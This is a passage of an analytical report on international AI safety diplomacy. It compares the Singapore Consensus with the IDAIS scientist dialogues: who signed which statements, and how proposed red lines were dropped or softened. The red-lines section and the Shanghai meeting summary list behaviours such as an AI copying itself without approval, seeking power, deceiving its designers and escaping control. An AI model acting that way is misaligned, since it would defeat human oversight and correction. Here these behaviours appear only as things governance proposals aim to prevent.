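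An incident channel and an exchange of testing practices are close to what Song and colleagues had in mind. But the governments did not mention the Consensus when they announced the dialogue, and they had agreed in May to talk, before Bengio and colleagues published their appeal to leaders. The scientists and the officials may have picked similar topics independently and for similar reasons, since warning a rival about an accident is one of the easier forms of cooperation.

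Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne did not mention a session of the AI dialogue in its report on the trip, but it did report that the US Commerce Department had moved that week to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. By 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

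## The overlap with the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Several people who drafted the Singapore Consensus had already signed joint statements about extreme risks from AI at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Yao started the series in October 2023. The first three sat on the planning committee for SCAI 2025, and Yao joined the steering committee for ISE 2026.

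The non-profit Safe AI Forum supports the meetings. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded it, and it takes no money from companies that develop AI, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI.

### What the five meetings asked for

The first meeting took place on 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Its 19 signatories wanted governments to register powerful models and to set red lines, with immediate shutdown for any AI system that crossed one. They also asked leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

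In March 2024 the scientists met in Beijing and proposed five red lines. They met again in Venice that September. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, asks states to prepare together for AI emergencies, to make developers show that highly capable models are safe before releasing them, and to fund research on checking safety claims.

Two more meetings followed SCAI 2025. The one in Shanghai in July 2025 was about AI systems that deceive people and escape their control. The signatories asked for safety checks before and after release, global red lines that outsiders could verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start.

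The London meeting in April 2026 was about criminals and terrorists using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The signatories asked states to treat this as a common threat and wrote that the US and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the statement in both languages under the title *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

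### Who had already signed

Of the 113 people listed in the 2025 Consensus, 17 had signed at least one of the first three IDAIS statements. This count comes from comparing the names given by Song and colleagues with the signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and on the FAR.AI page.

| Role or affiliation in Singapore | Earlier IDAIS signatories |
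|---|---|
| Expert Planning Committee | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Max Tegmark, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin |
| Other Chinese institutions | Chaochao Lu (Shanghai AI Laboratory), Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) |
| Singaporean institutions | Kwok-Yan Lam (Singapore's AI safety institute), Ong Chen Hui (IMDA), Hongjiang Zhang (WIZ.AI) |
| Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI | Fynn Heide, Saad Siddiqui, Adam Gleave |
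| Elsewhere | Benjamin Prud'homme (Mila), Karine Perset (OECD), Robert Trager (Oxford) |

The overlap is greatest among the committee members. Six of the eight had signed, all but Luke Ong and Tegan Maharaj, compared with 11 of the other 105 contributors. On the Chinese side, both committee members had signed, but only two of the other 13 contributors had.

Some of those newcomers were still close to the IDAIS circle. Dong Ting works at the Tsinghua center whose founding chair, Fu Ying, signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing and Venice. Jingyu Wang works at the Tsinghua institute that Xue directs. The contributor from BAAI worked under a chairman and a director who had both signed the Beijing statement. These ties don't prove that the newcomers shared their senior colleagues' views, but the newcomers were not a random sample of Chinese AI researchers.

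None of the eleven contributors from American companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) had signed an IDAIS statement before the Singapore conference. The chief executives of Zhipu and RealAI and the head of research at ByteDance had signed one in Beijing in March 2024, but the Singapore meeting thirteen months later listed no Chinese developers. So at least some senior people in Chinese companies were willing to sign a safety statement, and a more demanding one than Singapore's.

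The overlap in leadership was much the same in 2026. Eight of the 14 members of the new steering committee had signed one of the first four IDAIS statements, as had eight of the 22 contributors from Chinese institutions. Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Xu Wei of Tsinghua contributed in Singapore in 2025 and first signed an IDAIS statement in Shanghai that July. Hu Naying of CAICT and Pan Xudong of Fudan University signed the Shanghai statement and contributed to the Consensus a year later.

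### Separate organisations

There is no sign that IDAIS or the Safe AI Forum organised, funded or sponsored the Singapore meetings. Song and colleagues list no IDAIS statement among the research agendas they used as sources. CISS traced the discussions to Singapore's 2023 conference and the International AI Safety Report, without mentioning IDAIS. The secretariat for the 2026 Consensus came from IMDA, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, according to Bengio and colleagues.

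The two are therefore connected through individuals, though two of these people come close to making the connection more than personal. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, was an assistant chief executive of IMDA, the agency that organised SCAI 2025. Siddiqui, a researcher at the Safe AI Forum who helps to run IDAIS, was the second author of the paper by Bucknall and colleagues from which the Consensus took its idea of areas of mutual interest, the most political idea in the Singapore text.

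### Red lines

The biggest difference between the two sets of documents is in what they do with red lines. The Beijing signatories wanted no AI system to be able to do any of the following, as set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- copy or improve itself without human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- give substantial help to people designing weapons of mass destruction
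- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

They also proposed that, to enforce this, governments register the largest models and training runs, and developers be required to show that their systems would not cross a red line. A country would lose access to global markets if its rules did not pass an international audit. In Shanghai, the signatories again asked for red lines, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

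Song and colleagues mention red lines once in their section on auditing, where they list "developing technical 'red lines' or risk thresholds" among several topics for future work. A researcher working on this might ask which test would show that a model can copy itself, and what result should worry its developer. Such research would not require anyone to stop building the model. In the 2026 text, Bengio and colleagues go slightly further and want researchers to define red lines that are clear and "operationalizable", or precise enough to apply in practice.

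The Beijing signatories had also asked for methods of testing whether a system had crossed a red line. The Singapore conference in effect adopted the scientific part of their plan and left out the prohibitions and penalties.

This mainly helped the wider group gain members. An employee of OpenAI or a civil servant from the Japanese safety institute can easily agree that thresholds need research, but would find it much harder to endorse a plan that would shut some countries out of world markets, even as an individual. Leaving out the prohibitions also made room for people who doubt that AI will escape human control and might see little point in banning systems that seek power.

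In the Singapore text, the group gave up the ability to tell anyone that they had gone too far. If a developer released a model that could copy itself without permission, the Beijing signatories could point to the line it had crossed, but the developer would not have violated anything in the Singapore text. More research may not settle where the red lines should go. Dong Ting, who spoke on risk assessment at SCAI 2025, now argues for independent technical checks on AI models, but in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) she expects the question to remain contentious even with such checks.

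This loss was smaller than it looks, because the Beijing statement was not binding either. Research can also make a red line more useful, because without tests nobody can tell whether a developer has respected it. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, both of which had sent people to Singapore, published a framework with red lines and early-warning signs for dangers such as self-replication and cyberattacks. A companion report tested 18 leading models against them, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

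IDAIS has since moved some way towards thresholds itself. The London statement asks governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, though it does not use the phrase "red lines". Its signatories also wrote that some AI systems could already carry out attacks that used to take specialists weeks. In 2024 they had wanted no system to be able to do serious damage this way, but by 2026 they were discussing who should have access to systems that might be able to. They still wanted the thresholds written into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", which is far more than the Singapore group has asked for.

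### Access to officials

On the second day in Beijing, IDAIS scientists presented the red lines to senior officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, FAR.AI's account of the meeting. In Shanghai, the scientists again met senior officials and technology executives. FAR.AI did not name the officials in either account or report any promise from them, and officials may express enthusiasm to famous guests without intending to act.

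*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Zhang Ya-Qin as saying that many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. He is well placed to know, but he is also a founder of IDAIS and did not give an example.

Some evidence supports a looser version of his claim. According to a 2025 Carnegie Endowment study by Singer and colleagues, Chinese interest in AI safety began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and their presence at international events helped make it a legitimate policy concern at home. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke publicly about the risk of losing control of AI, apparently for the first time. But DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion published at Stanford, includes a warning against reading too much into this. It is unclear whether China's leaders worry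 about the same problem as the safety researchers, or more broadly about AI weakening human judgement and power.

Singapore offered the scientists a different route to governments. Its own government hosted the conference, so a minister was present from the start. The Consensus could then reach other governments through the roundtable in May and through bodies in which Singapore is active. For example, IMDA officials noted in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that Singapore chairs the working group on AI governance of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. This is a good way to reach the governments of Indonesia or Vietnam, but it gave the scientists no particular access to those of China or the United States.

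None of IDAIS's five meetings took place in the US, and the organisers' accounts do not describe any session with serving American officials. Western scientists have been able to argue for red lines in front of Chinese officials, but their Chinese colleagues have had no similar chance in Washington.

### Trust or repetition

IDAIS may have built the trust that made the Singapore conference possible. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the series to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, and which helped bring about several arms control treaties. On this view, regular meetings teach each side what the other can sign and which words will cause trouble at home. By April 2025 Xue and Zhang had attended IDAIS meetings with Bengio and Russell more than once, and that experience would have been useful to a committee that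 had to draft a document covering a whole field.

The Venice statement's signatories had also asked states to treat AI safety "as a cooperative area of academic and technical activity", separate from the wider competition over AI. Seven months later in Singapore, Song and colleagues listed safety research that competitors could share. The contacts have continued since. In March 2026 Heide led a Safe AI Forum delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). CGAIG's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026) describes a workshop the forum co-organised in Shanghai that month, where a forum researcher presented ways for China and the US to verify each other's claims about AI.

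However, IDAIS was only one of several places where these people could have come to trust each other. Bengio and Zhang had both worked on the International AI Safety Report. Tsinghua and the Carnegie Endowment held an unofficial online dialogue on AI three weeks before SCAI 2025, according to CISS (2025). Agreeing on a list of research topics also may not have required much trust. Dong argues that rebuilding trust before cooperating is the wrong order, since the two sides in Cold War arms control did not trust each other and so relied on inspections and satellites.

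The less flattering reading is that people who already agreed signed another statement. This fits the planning committee well. Someone who has called for a ban on AI systems that deceive their designers concedes nothing by agreeing that deception deserves study. Six of the eight drafters had been on record since 2023 or 2024 as sharing the agreement on AI safety that Tegmark said the meeting showed. Their names on the Consensus therefore add almost nothing to what was already known about relations between American and Chinese scientists.

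It fits the other contributors less well, because about nine in ten of them had not signed an IDAIS statement before. Their involvement, particularly that of company staff, makes the Consensus evidence of agreement beyond IDAIS. But they were responding to a draft by people who mostly agreed already, in a process that made agreement easy. The Singapore conference therefore reached agreement among more people than IDAIS had, but they agreed on less.

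The repetition reading seems the better guide to what the Consensus proves, even if the trust reading is right about how it came to be written. Both meetings drew on people who already cared about AI safety, so neither can show what most AI researchers in China or the US think. A survey of ordinary researchers in both countries would be a better test. Without one, the most informative names are those with no history in the series, such as the three contributors from Alibaba, Ant Group and Huawei who joined in 2026, none of whom had signed any of the first four IDAIS statements.
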